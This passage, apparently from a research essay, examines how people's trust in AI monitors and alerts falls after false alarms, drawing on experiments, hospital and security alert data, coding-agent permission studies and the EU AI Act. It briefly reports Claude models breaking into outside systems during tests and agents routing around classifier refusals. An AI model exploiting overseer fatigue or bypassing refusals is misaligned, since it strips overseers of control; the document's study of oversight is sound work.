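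Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a related model in which trust is the weighted number of successes divided by the weighted number of all outcomes. It settles at the same level as the simple model, but each new outcome matters less as experience grows. They fitted it to 39 people who steered four simulated drones while the drones sent yes-or-no alerts about threats. For most participants, failures had more weight than successes. The model predicted trust ratings better than two older models, but not for everybody. Some people's trust rose and fell throughout, and four people reported almost no trust at any point, so no record of successes would have raised their trust.

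*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) reports another experiment, in which a robot's failure had 1.2 times the weight of a success (4.54 versus 3.79). The table applies these ratios to a set of alerts, 8% of which are real.

| Weight of a failure compared with a success | Where the ratio comes from | Settled trust |
|---|---|---|
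| 1 | Equal steps | 8% |
| 1.2 | Robot experiment | 7% |
| 1.4 to 2 | Final ratings in the picture task | 4% to 6% |
| 6 | Illustration | 1.4% |

On these estimates, the overseer would discount the alerts but should still act on them. This extrapolates a long way, because the computers in the picture and drone tasks were right at least 70% of the time, and a trust rating is not a probability. But the fall to 1.4% requires a much stronger reaction to failure than these experiments found.

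The imbalance may not be a fixed trait. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI system's answers with its stated confidence and judged whether each answer was right. The system overstated its confidence for some people and understated it for others. The fitted step sizes differed between these conditions, and people learned most from the most informative errors. Trust in humans can also move unevenly. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* reports asymmetric updating in a repeated game about trusting a partner with money. However, *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, notes that studies fitting such models have reached different results.

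### Recovery without any attempt at repair

A betting game provides the best evidence that the three kinds of recovery differ. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence in that answer. Participants decided whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. After ten normal questions, some participants saw a run of wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, before the system returned to normal.

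| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

People who saw five confident errors became almost as good at judging the system's answers as the control group, who saw none, but their bets didn't recover at all. After question 40, they could expect to win about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.7 cents for the control group, mostly because they bet less. Even the control group was too cautious, since anyone who is right 90% of the time in such a game should bet the full 10 cents.

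After a single confident error, bets fell by only about half a cent, which could be chance. The premise therefore fits a run of serious errors better than a single mistake. Some lasting caution was also reasonable, since participants had no assurance that the system wouldn't have another run of errors.

Trust also fell in areas where the system was performing well. When Dhuliawala and colleagues put all the confident errors in either maths or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. Similarly, an overseer who loses patience with false alarms about backups may start to doubt alerts about stolen passwords.

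In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, which Joslyn and LeClerc also published in 2012, students' distrust persisted after the forecasts improved. Half of the students saw 60 nights of fairly accurate temperature forecasts followed by 60 nights of forecasts that were off by twice as much on average. The other half saw the inaccurate forecasts first. On a scale from 1 to 5, students who began with the accurate forecasts gave them a trust rating of 2.86. Students who began with the inaccurate forecasts rated them 2.02 and the later, accurate ones only 2.36, a rise that closed about 40% of the gap between the two groups' initial ratings.

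The students also made worse decisions. With the accurate forecasts, the avoidable cost averaged $111 a night for students who saw them first and $169 for students who saw them second. Even among students who were given the chance of frost as a percentage, the avoidable cost rose from $91 to $165. Part of the rise may be unrelated to trust, though. LeClerc notes that many students had used up their virtual money by the last month, which may have made them reckless or bored. A group that saw accurate forecasts throughout would have made the comparison cleaner.

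With feedback, people can quickly recover their ability to judge a system. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, nobody told the people facing the overconfident system that its confidence was too high, but they went from judging its answers correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten.

Without feedback, people may not adjust at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance on the helpful model tended to start high rather than build up gradually, and it fell only when people saw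 evidence of errors.

An overseer finds out whether an alert was correct by investigating it, so one who has given up on the monitor gets almost no feedback. Even if each success would raise trust a lot, it cannot do so when the overseer never sees it.

### Early and late errors

The model used by Guo and Yang implies that an early mistake harms trust more than a late one, because each new outcome counts for less as the record grows. If trust of 0.80 rests on only five equally weighted outcomes, one more failure lowers it to 0.67. If it rests on a hundred, one more failure lowers it to 0.79. A careful learner would also adjust less after a long record.

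*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports that, among people using driving automation, the first poor performance lowered trust much more than later ones did. Trust then grew more slowly than it had at the beginning. The first failure may do more harm because it is the first, regardless of when it happens. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which trust fell sharply even though a pump first failed only on the 26th trial of the main session.

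LeClerc's students provide a more direct test, since both groups saw the same two sets of forecasts in different orders. Students who saw the bad forecasts first made worse decisions with the good ones. Seeing the good forecasts first made little difference to decisions based on the bad ones, which had an avoidable cost of $412 a night, compared with $420 when the bad forecasts came first. A good start therefore gave the forecaster little protection, at least against 60 nights of bad forecasts.

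In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 participants rated a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. Only the third answer was wrong. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later, though some participants' comments expressed lasting distrust. The paper concludes that early errors may damage trust irrevocably, but the experiment cannot show that a later error would have done less harm, because every participant saw the error at the same early point.

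A new monitor is particularly exposed to this problem, if it exists. If 8% of its alerts are true, there is a 66% chance that its first five are all false.

### Apologies and explanations

Researchers in human-robot interaction usually study four ways to repair trust: apologising, explaining, promising to do better and denying fault. A review cited in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results for all four.

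Webb and colleagues tested an explanation in a computer game in which 38 participants put out fires in a building with the help of a robot. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called. Half the players saw the message "I'm busy", and the other half read that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. In both versions the robot was helping someone, and it became available again after 30 seconds.

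Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested an apology with a real four-legged robot and 30 participants. The robot delivered bricks for a small wall in one task and counted the remaining bricks in another. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

| Experiment | What people saw after the failure | Share of lost trust regained |
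|---|---|---|
| Firefighting game | "I'm busy" | 51% |
| Firefighting game | Explanation | 98% |
| Delivering bricks | Apology | 44% |
| Counting bricks | Apology | 38% |

The explanation did not reduce the initial loss of trust. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell from 7.95 to 4.74 with an explanation and from 8.11 to 4.26 without one. The difference appeared later, as the robot went back to helping. By the end, trust was 7.89 in the group with an explanation and 6.21 in the group without one.

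The estimate is uncertain because each group had only 19 people. Results from a longer questionnaire weaken it further, since scores fell almost as much with an explanation (5.8 points) as without one (6.4 points) between the start and end of the experiment. Players also needed the robot for some of the fires, so the game could not show whether an explanation makes people more willing to use it.

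The apology results are harder to interpret. Naderi and colleagues compared each person's trust before and after the apology, so some of the lost trust might have returned without it. In the firefighting game, half of the lost trust came back after a curt message and some ordinary good work. The apology also mainly improved ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence, which is what matters in a monitor, recovered only partly.

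The trivia study compared three other remedies: showing the language model's confidence, explaining what it could do, and letting users give feedback. Trust recovered equally well with each. Every participant got one of the three, so it is unclear whether the remedies helped or trust would have recovered anyway.

Evidence about repeated failures is thinner. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot kept making mistakes and tried all four kinds of repair, none of which fully restored trust. Webb and colleagues point out that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover, though people often take the result to mean that repair becomes less effective with repetition. A monitor that sends eleven false alarms for every real one would leave even less time for trust to recover between mistakes.

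### Whether a false alarm calls for repair

Most of these experiments involve a system that made a mistake, but a calibrated monitor that gives a run an 8% risk has not made a mistake just because the run proves harmless. An apology would mislead the overseer by implying that the alert was an error. A promise to do better would be worse, since flagging fewer harmless runs could mean missing more dangerous ones. A denial would be accurate, but after the fifteenth alert on a harmless run it would probably sound like an excuse.

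After a false alarm, the monitor could honestly tell the overseer that the agent copied a large number of files to a new address, that about 8 in 100 such cases have been thefts, and that this one was a backup. The closest parallel is the firefighting robot, which also had a good reason for what it did, and trust recovered better when players knew the reason. Webb and colleagues also cite a study by Bai and Chen in which explanations worked best when they attributed a robot's failure to outside circumstances. But the firefighting robot disappointed its player once and then behaved well for the rest of the game. The monitor would have to explain false alarms about a thousand times a year, and no experiment here tested anything like that.

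Trust may also need less repair when a wrong answer was given with low confidence. In the betting game, the system normally gave wrong answers 30% of the time, always with a stated confidence of 55% or less. People in the control group saw these errors throughout, and their bets still rose. Confident wrong answers did lasting damage. By that standard, a harmless run rated at 8% resembles the errors people tolerated, unlike one rated at 90%.

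The comparison is too favorable to the monitor in one respect, because players could use the system's low confidence to win money by betting that a doubtful answer was wrong. By contrast, an overseer who pauses an agent at 8% usually loses half a day of a team's work. The picture-recognition experiment suggests that such losses matter, because a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when participants ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 when they kept the right one. A false alarm that the overseer can dismiss in two minutes should therefore lower trust less than one that stops the team for half a day.

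Some false alarms expose a real fault, as with the monitor that flags every routine backup. An apology is then accurate, and so is a promise if the developers have fixed the fault. If they apologise for every harmless alert, the overseer cannot tell which apologies refer to a fault and which only to bad luck.

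## People who oversee automated systems at work

The seventh premise is that overseers at work behave like participants in experiments. They may not, because professionals have training, answer for what goes wrong, and often have information about a case that the system lacks. They also receive alerts for years, while most participants received them for an hour.

Workplace records show that professionals ignore many alerts, but rarely show why. A doctor who dismisses an alert may have lost trust in the system, be worn out by interruptions, fear blame for a delay, or have correctly judged that the patient is in no danger.

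### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's record and interrupts the doctor with an alert if it finds a problem, such as an allergy to the drug. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the early research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined whether clinicians were right to override medication alerts. Clinicians received 157,483 alerts over three years and overrode 53% of them. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. In a 2018 study of hospital inpatients, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 73% of alerts and that 60% of the overrides were appropriate. If the samples are typical,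 clinicians wrongly dismissed about 25 of every 100 alerts in the first study and 29 in the second, a much smaller difference than the one between the override rates.

In the outpatient study, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about prescribing for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well clinicians handle alerts.

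In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for alert fatigue among 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same patient visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But their response to a newly introduced reminder did not decline over time, as it should have if each uninformative alert had reduced their trust. Ignoring a repeat may also be sensible, since the clinician has usually dealt with the matter already.

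### Sepsis predictions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters, so many hospitals use software that predicts it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested one such model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model flagged 18% of the stays, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

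An alert from this model raises the chance of sepsis only from 7% to 12%, so a doctor who gives it little attention isn't showing much bias. A quick look at the patient may still be worthwhile because it takes little effort, but giving strong antibiotics to every flagged patient would be much harder to justify.

Doctors responded far more often to a better system, a sepsis warning system called TREWS developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases and that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts. They confirmed only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they kept checking alerts even though they dismissed most of them.

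In a companion study of five hospitals, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. This suggests that slow responses increase deaths. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they did not assign the delays at random, and doctors may respond fastest to the patients who are easiest to diagnose and treat.

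### Child-welfare screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate. A statistical tool uses the family's records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Staff need a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring reports without investigating.

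For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong without staff knowing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Staff were more likely to go against the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where that required a supervisor's approval.

This is some of the best evidence that professionals can ignore a machine selectively. The staff had heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and could notice when a score didn't fit. However, they never learned that particular scores were errors, so the study doesn't test how people react to a visible mistake. It is also hard to say how many high scores were accurate, because the county learns much less about families it does not investigate.

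Someone who oversees AI agents is in a similar position when the monitor flags a task they assigned themselves. But when the alert is about an unfamiliar agent's work, they may have no information of their own to weigh against it.

### Security alerts

Security analysts receive the most alerts, though the data on those alerts is the weakest. The security company Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 analysts for *2023 State of Threat Detection* and found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. Analysts said they could not deal with 67% of them and that 83% were false alarms.

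These estimates come from a company that sells a remedy, and they are hard to take literally. If the other 17% were real attacks, an average team would face about 760 a day, and would ignore about 510 of them if it chose which alerts to read at random. Few companies could survive this, so either the "real" alerts include many trivial ones or analysts are good at choosing which to read.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*, and found a likely reason for much of the neglect. Analysts attributed most of their false alarms to what they call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the activity it was designed to detect, but the company had a legitimate reason for that activity. The routine backup that looks like a theft is one example, and an analyst who recognises the backup is right to move on.

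People who oversee automated systems sometimes pass over real alerts. In 2013, hackers stole 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek (2014) reported in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* that Target's security software had detected the intrusion and a team in Bangalore had told headquarters, but nobody there stopped it. Target replied that its staff had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. We can't tell whether that was a bad decision without knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless.

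### Coding agents' permission requests

For many people, overseeing an AI agent mostly means answering its requests for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue". In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it put the rate at 97% and inferred that many users approve requests by reflex.

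That may be true, but the rate doesn't show it. Suppose users receive 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user and a careless one could have identical approval rates:

| User | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Careless | 0 of 10 | 300 | 97% |

A user who rejected the dangerous requests and nothing else would approve 99.9%, which looks worse than either.

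Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some of what they approve. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure their attention to danger.

The rate also excludes people who have stopped answering permission requests. About 62% of users have either used a mode that bypasses these requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

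A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated classifier, a model that judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught just six that the classifier missed, so together they would have blocked 943.

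Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, or testers may have learned from a long run of harmless requests that reading them was a waste of time. If testers worked at different speeds, those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study probably overstates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. The study is also a company's evidence for its own product. Still, 86% is a very high miss rate for commands that were supposed to be obvious.

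The result also shows why over-reliance and discounting are hard to separate here. A tester who approves the command both trusts the agent too much and gives the warning too little weight, even without an earlier error by the machine. Most requests don't include a statement that something is wrong, so they resemble a form to sign more than an alert at 8%. People might read an explicit warning more carefully.

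The same pattern appeared in real sessions, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### How many flagged cases people review

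Laboratories use software to filter alerts so that their staff aren't flooded with them. In the classifier's two-stage design, a quick check flags anything suspicious, then a slower one reviews those flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's agents, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly flagged only 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions that had gone too far.

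Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the quick check would catch 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 8,490 false alarms, so about 1.1% of its alarms would be correct. Both stages together would catch 83 and raise about 400 false alarms, so about 17% of the alarms would be correct.

Most of these false alarms never reach a person, so they don't wear out anyone's patience. The classifier sends its refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user hears about refusals only after three in a row or twenty in a session.

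Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not obviously permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. Users have an advantage over the classifier in judging consent because they know what they meant.

Staff can end up seeing only a tiny fraction of what a monitor flags. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that went through Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one of the company's monitors flags material that includes roughly half of the text from its agents at some point. A second stage removes false positives, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. That is around seven a day, roughly twice as many as the imaginary company's overseer receives.

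A larger search shows why people cannot read everything. After Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents the company already knew about. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts.

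Figures on how many reviewed cases prove real are rarer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one review. About 50,000 outside workers had used models without the usual safeguards, and a later check flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from internal teams or authorised testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clear case of worrying misuse.

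If the explanations were right, the reviewers used good judgment in setting aside the other 1,135, because they knew something about the transcripts that the filter did not take into account. The 62 empty cases are weak evidence about the filter. If 8% of such cases were real, a run of 62 with none would happen less than 1% of the time, but if 4% were real, it would happen about 8% of the time. With a possible bioweapon at stake, even a much smaller share would justify reading all 62.

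OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. It could use the same material to measure how well its human responders perform, by mixing simulated cases into their ordinary work and recording their responses.

### Telling the causes apart

These cases only partly support the seventh premise. Clinicians respond less when they receive many alerts, much as Manzey's participants did when they had a third task. But the child-welfare staff ignored wrong scores more than right ones, and the air traffic controllers kept responding to alerts that were often false. Training might help too, since West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. None of the workplace studies isolates how a visible error affects the response to the next alert, which is the most important evidence for the pessimistic argument.

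To find out, an employer would have to record more than whether the overseer clicked "ignore":

| Cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Distrust after errors | Response falls after a false alarm, even in a quiet week, and overseers underestimate how many alerts are real |
| Fatigue | Response and reading time fall as alerts accumulate, and recover after a break |
| Incentives and blame | Overseers estimate the risk correctly but still do not act, and act more when a pause costs them nothing personally |
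| Correct judgment | Ignored alerts prove harmless much more often than the alerts overseers act on |

Correct judgment is the easiest to check, but only if someone investigates alerts that the overseer ignored. Suppose the company's overseer ignores 800 of the year's 1,089 alerts. If the overseer chose no better than chance, about 66 of the 800 were real. If the overseer chose well, perhaps 8 were real, or 1%, and ignoring them was right because a pause is worthwhile only when the chance of real danger is above 2%. Investigating a random 100 of the ignored alerts would usually show which was the case. Four or more real dangers would suggest chance and fewer would suggest skill, with either conclusion wrong less than 4% of the time.

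Distrust and fatigue are harder to separate, because a busy week brings both more false alarms and more work. The company could test them separately by giving some overseers fewer alerts with the same precision, and others the same number of alerts with higher precision. If only the first group's responses improve, the problem is the number of alerts, and persuading people that the monitor is accurate will do little to help.

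The company needs a different check to see whether incentives affect overseers' decisions. Pausing an agent immediately annoys the team waiting for its work, while a danger that gets through may never be traced to one decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use agents often have to supervise them as well, so the person deciding whether to stop the work also wants it finished. The company could ask overseers to estimate the risk before each decision, and use a central budget to pay the cost of pauses for a randomly chosen half of them.

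Overseers can ignore alerts for several reasons at once, and one reason can give way to another. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation weakens the skills needed to supervise it, an idea that goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". An overseer who ignores alerts about backups because they understand the storage system may still ignore them years later, when the system has changed and they no longer understand it. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position statement that draws on studies of many kinds of AI use, so it gives a reason to keep auditing experienced overseers but does little to show how fast their skills decline.

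### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. A monitor for a company's coding agents would not usually count as high-risk. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

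The Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias, and must be free to disregard or override the output in any particular situation.

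The article doesn't name the opposite tendency. That omission makes sense for a system that recommends whom to hire, where the feared mistake is that a person approves a bad recommendation without scrutiny, but it doesn't suit an alarm. When a sepsis warning is right, ignoring it can harm the patient, and a hospital that trains its doctors only to resist automation bias might make them more likely to ignore it.

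Other parts of the law could help. An overseer who properly understands a system's limits should also know when it is reliable. The Act also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. A regulator could read these duties as covering overseers who ignore good alerts, but nothing requires employers to measure how often this happens.

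Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, counting any harm that human intervention introduces. The most demanding form of oversight requires people to correct wrong outputs while trusting a system that works well. Under that standard, an employer would have to investigate a sample of the alerts its staff dismissed as well as a sample of those they followed.

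## Designs for presenting alerts and track records

A good design should make overseers more likely to act on good alerts without making them more likely to act on bad ones. A good alert is one worth acting on, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. In the company's case, any alert with a true risk above 2% is good, because a pause costs a fiftieth of the damage it prevents. A bad alert might come from a monitor that reports 8% when the true risk is 1%, or concern an agent with no access to anything valuable.

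Many designs only make people more willing to follow a system, so they pass the first test but fail the second. This is a problem for a company that does not yet know how good its monitor is.

### Graded alarms

A plain alarm gives the same signal whether danger is nearly certain or only remotely possible. A graded alarm has several levels, such as red for probable danger and yellow for possible danger.

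*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* compared binary alarms with graded ones in a simulated chemical plant. Each of the 44 students handled 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty, and could not check any of them. Every system raised 68 alerts. The binary system showed every alert in red, while the graded systems divided the same alerts into two or three colours. After a practice round, the researchers told the students exactly how often each colour was right.

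| System | Colour | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two colours | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three colours | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three colours | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two alert colours than with one, and fewest with three, because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not clearly change, although with about 15 students per group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. If students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, they caught about 16 of the 29 flagged faults with one colour, 17 with two and 20 with three.

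Students lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair, so they were right to ignore a warning that meant an 18% chance of a fault. The company's overseer should not ignore such a warning, because a miss there does fifty times as much harm as a pause. An alert at 8% would be yellow in any scheme like this one, and the students acted on only one in 34 yellow warnings even when the chance of a fault was 18%.

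Suppose the company split its 1,089 yearly alerts into 160 red ones, of which 38% are real, and 929 yellow ones, of which 3.2% are real. Pausing is worthwhile for both colours. If the colours led overseers to pause at every red alert but only 3% of the yellow ones, the yearly cost would be about $2.14 million. That is less than the $3.29 million for acting on a random half of plain alerts, but more than the $1.59 million for acting on all of them. Overseers would let through about 29 of the 30 dangers marked yellow.

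Grading alerts may be more useful for deciding what to check. In a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, people who had graded alerts and could inspect the containers checked 92% of the yellow warnings and only 37% of the red alarms. They also got more of their other work done than people with a plain alarm.

The benefit of three colours may also have little to do with their number. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students treated yellow much like green and acted on most amber alerts, as if they had a plain alarm with a stricter threshold. When the same laboratory later gave some students such an alarm, those students missed fewer faults than students with graded alarms, because they acted on nearly every alarm.

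Extra alert levels also do not make up for a very sensitive alarm. In four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks, and that graded alerts did not reduce this effect.

The company could instead use colour to show what the overseer should do. Alerts at 3% and 38% would then share the colour for "pause", and the probability would help the overseer decide which agent to investigate first. None of these experiments tested this design.

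### Letting people adjust the figure

After their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accuracy. They could use a model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, while others could make limited changes.

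| Changes allowed | Chose the model: laboratory, 288 people | Chose the model: online, 816 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

The size of the permitted change had little effect on whether people chose the model. People who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model almost as often as people who could move it by 10, and on average they moved it by 1.3 percentiles. They seem to have wanted some say in the forecast, however small. Their forecasts were also more accurate than those of people who could change nothing, mainly because more of them used the model.

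These people chose before seeing any results. A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the benefit lasts after people see errors. Everyone made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off those forecasts were, and chose a method for ten more. Over 80% of each group continued to use the model in some way.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
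|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so the results in the table partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better. A limit seems to keep the benefit of giving people a say while preventing their worst changes.

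Letting people adjust forecasts does poorly on the second test, though. In a further experiment, people were more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier participant with no expertise if they could adjust them. Having a little control apparently makes people more accepting of both good and bad forecasters.

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the main result and also found that letting people influence the algorithm's design reduced aversion much less than letting them alter its output. This suggests that inviting overseers to help configure the monitor would achieve less than letting them change what it reports.

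This is harder to apply to alerts, because an overseer has to either pause the agent or let it run. If the overseer could adjust an 8% estimate by up to 2 points, it would stay between 6% and 10%, and pausing would always be the right decision. If the overseer could adjust it by up to 7 points, they could lower it to 1% and discount the alert. It might be better to let the overseer choose how to intervene, for example by cutting off the agent's network access while it continues with local work. The overseer would then have a real choice while still acting on the danger, but this is a guess based on forecasting experiments.

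### Showing how the model works

People may distrust a model because they can't see how it reaches its answers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing people how the model works would help, and whether it could replace the freedom to adjust the model's predictions. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Half saw graphs of how each factor changed the model's prediction.

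The model added up a separate contribution from each factor:

prediction = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of time of day + …

The graphs therefore showed how the model actually worked, not a simplified version. But 63.9% of the people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

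Accuracy followed the same pattern. The average error was 128 bicycles for people who had to take or leave the model's predictions, 110 for those with limited adjustment and 100 for those who could adjust freely. The average error was 109 with the graphs and 116 without them, a difference that again could be chance. Transparency and adjustment did not clearly strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

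Free adjustment did better than limited adjustment here, though limited adjustment had done better with test scores. The difference was not statistically clear this time, and the free group had an advantage because all its members saw the model's predictions, while people in the limited group who turned the model down never did. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had seen its predictions.

This experiment could have missed a small benefit from transparency, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect one reliably. The graphs also described the model in general, while an overseer wants to know why the monitor flagged a particular run. A short reason, such as "the agent copied 4,000 customer records to an address it had never used", gives the overseer something to check. That could pass the second test as well as the first, since the overseer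 could recognize a bad alert by its weak reason.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which giving people too much information about a model made them follow its wrong decisions more often, as well as its right ones.

### Deciding before seeing the alert

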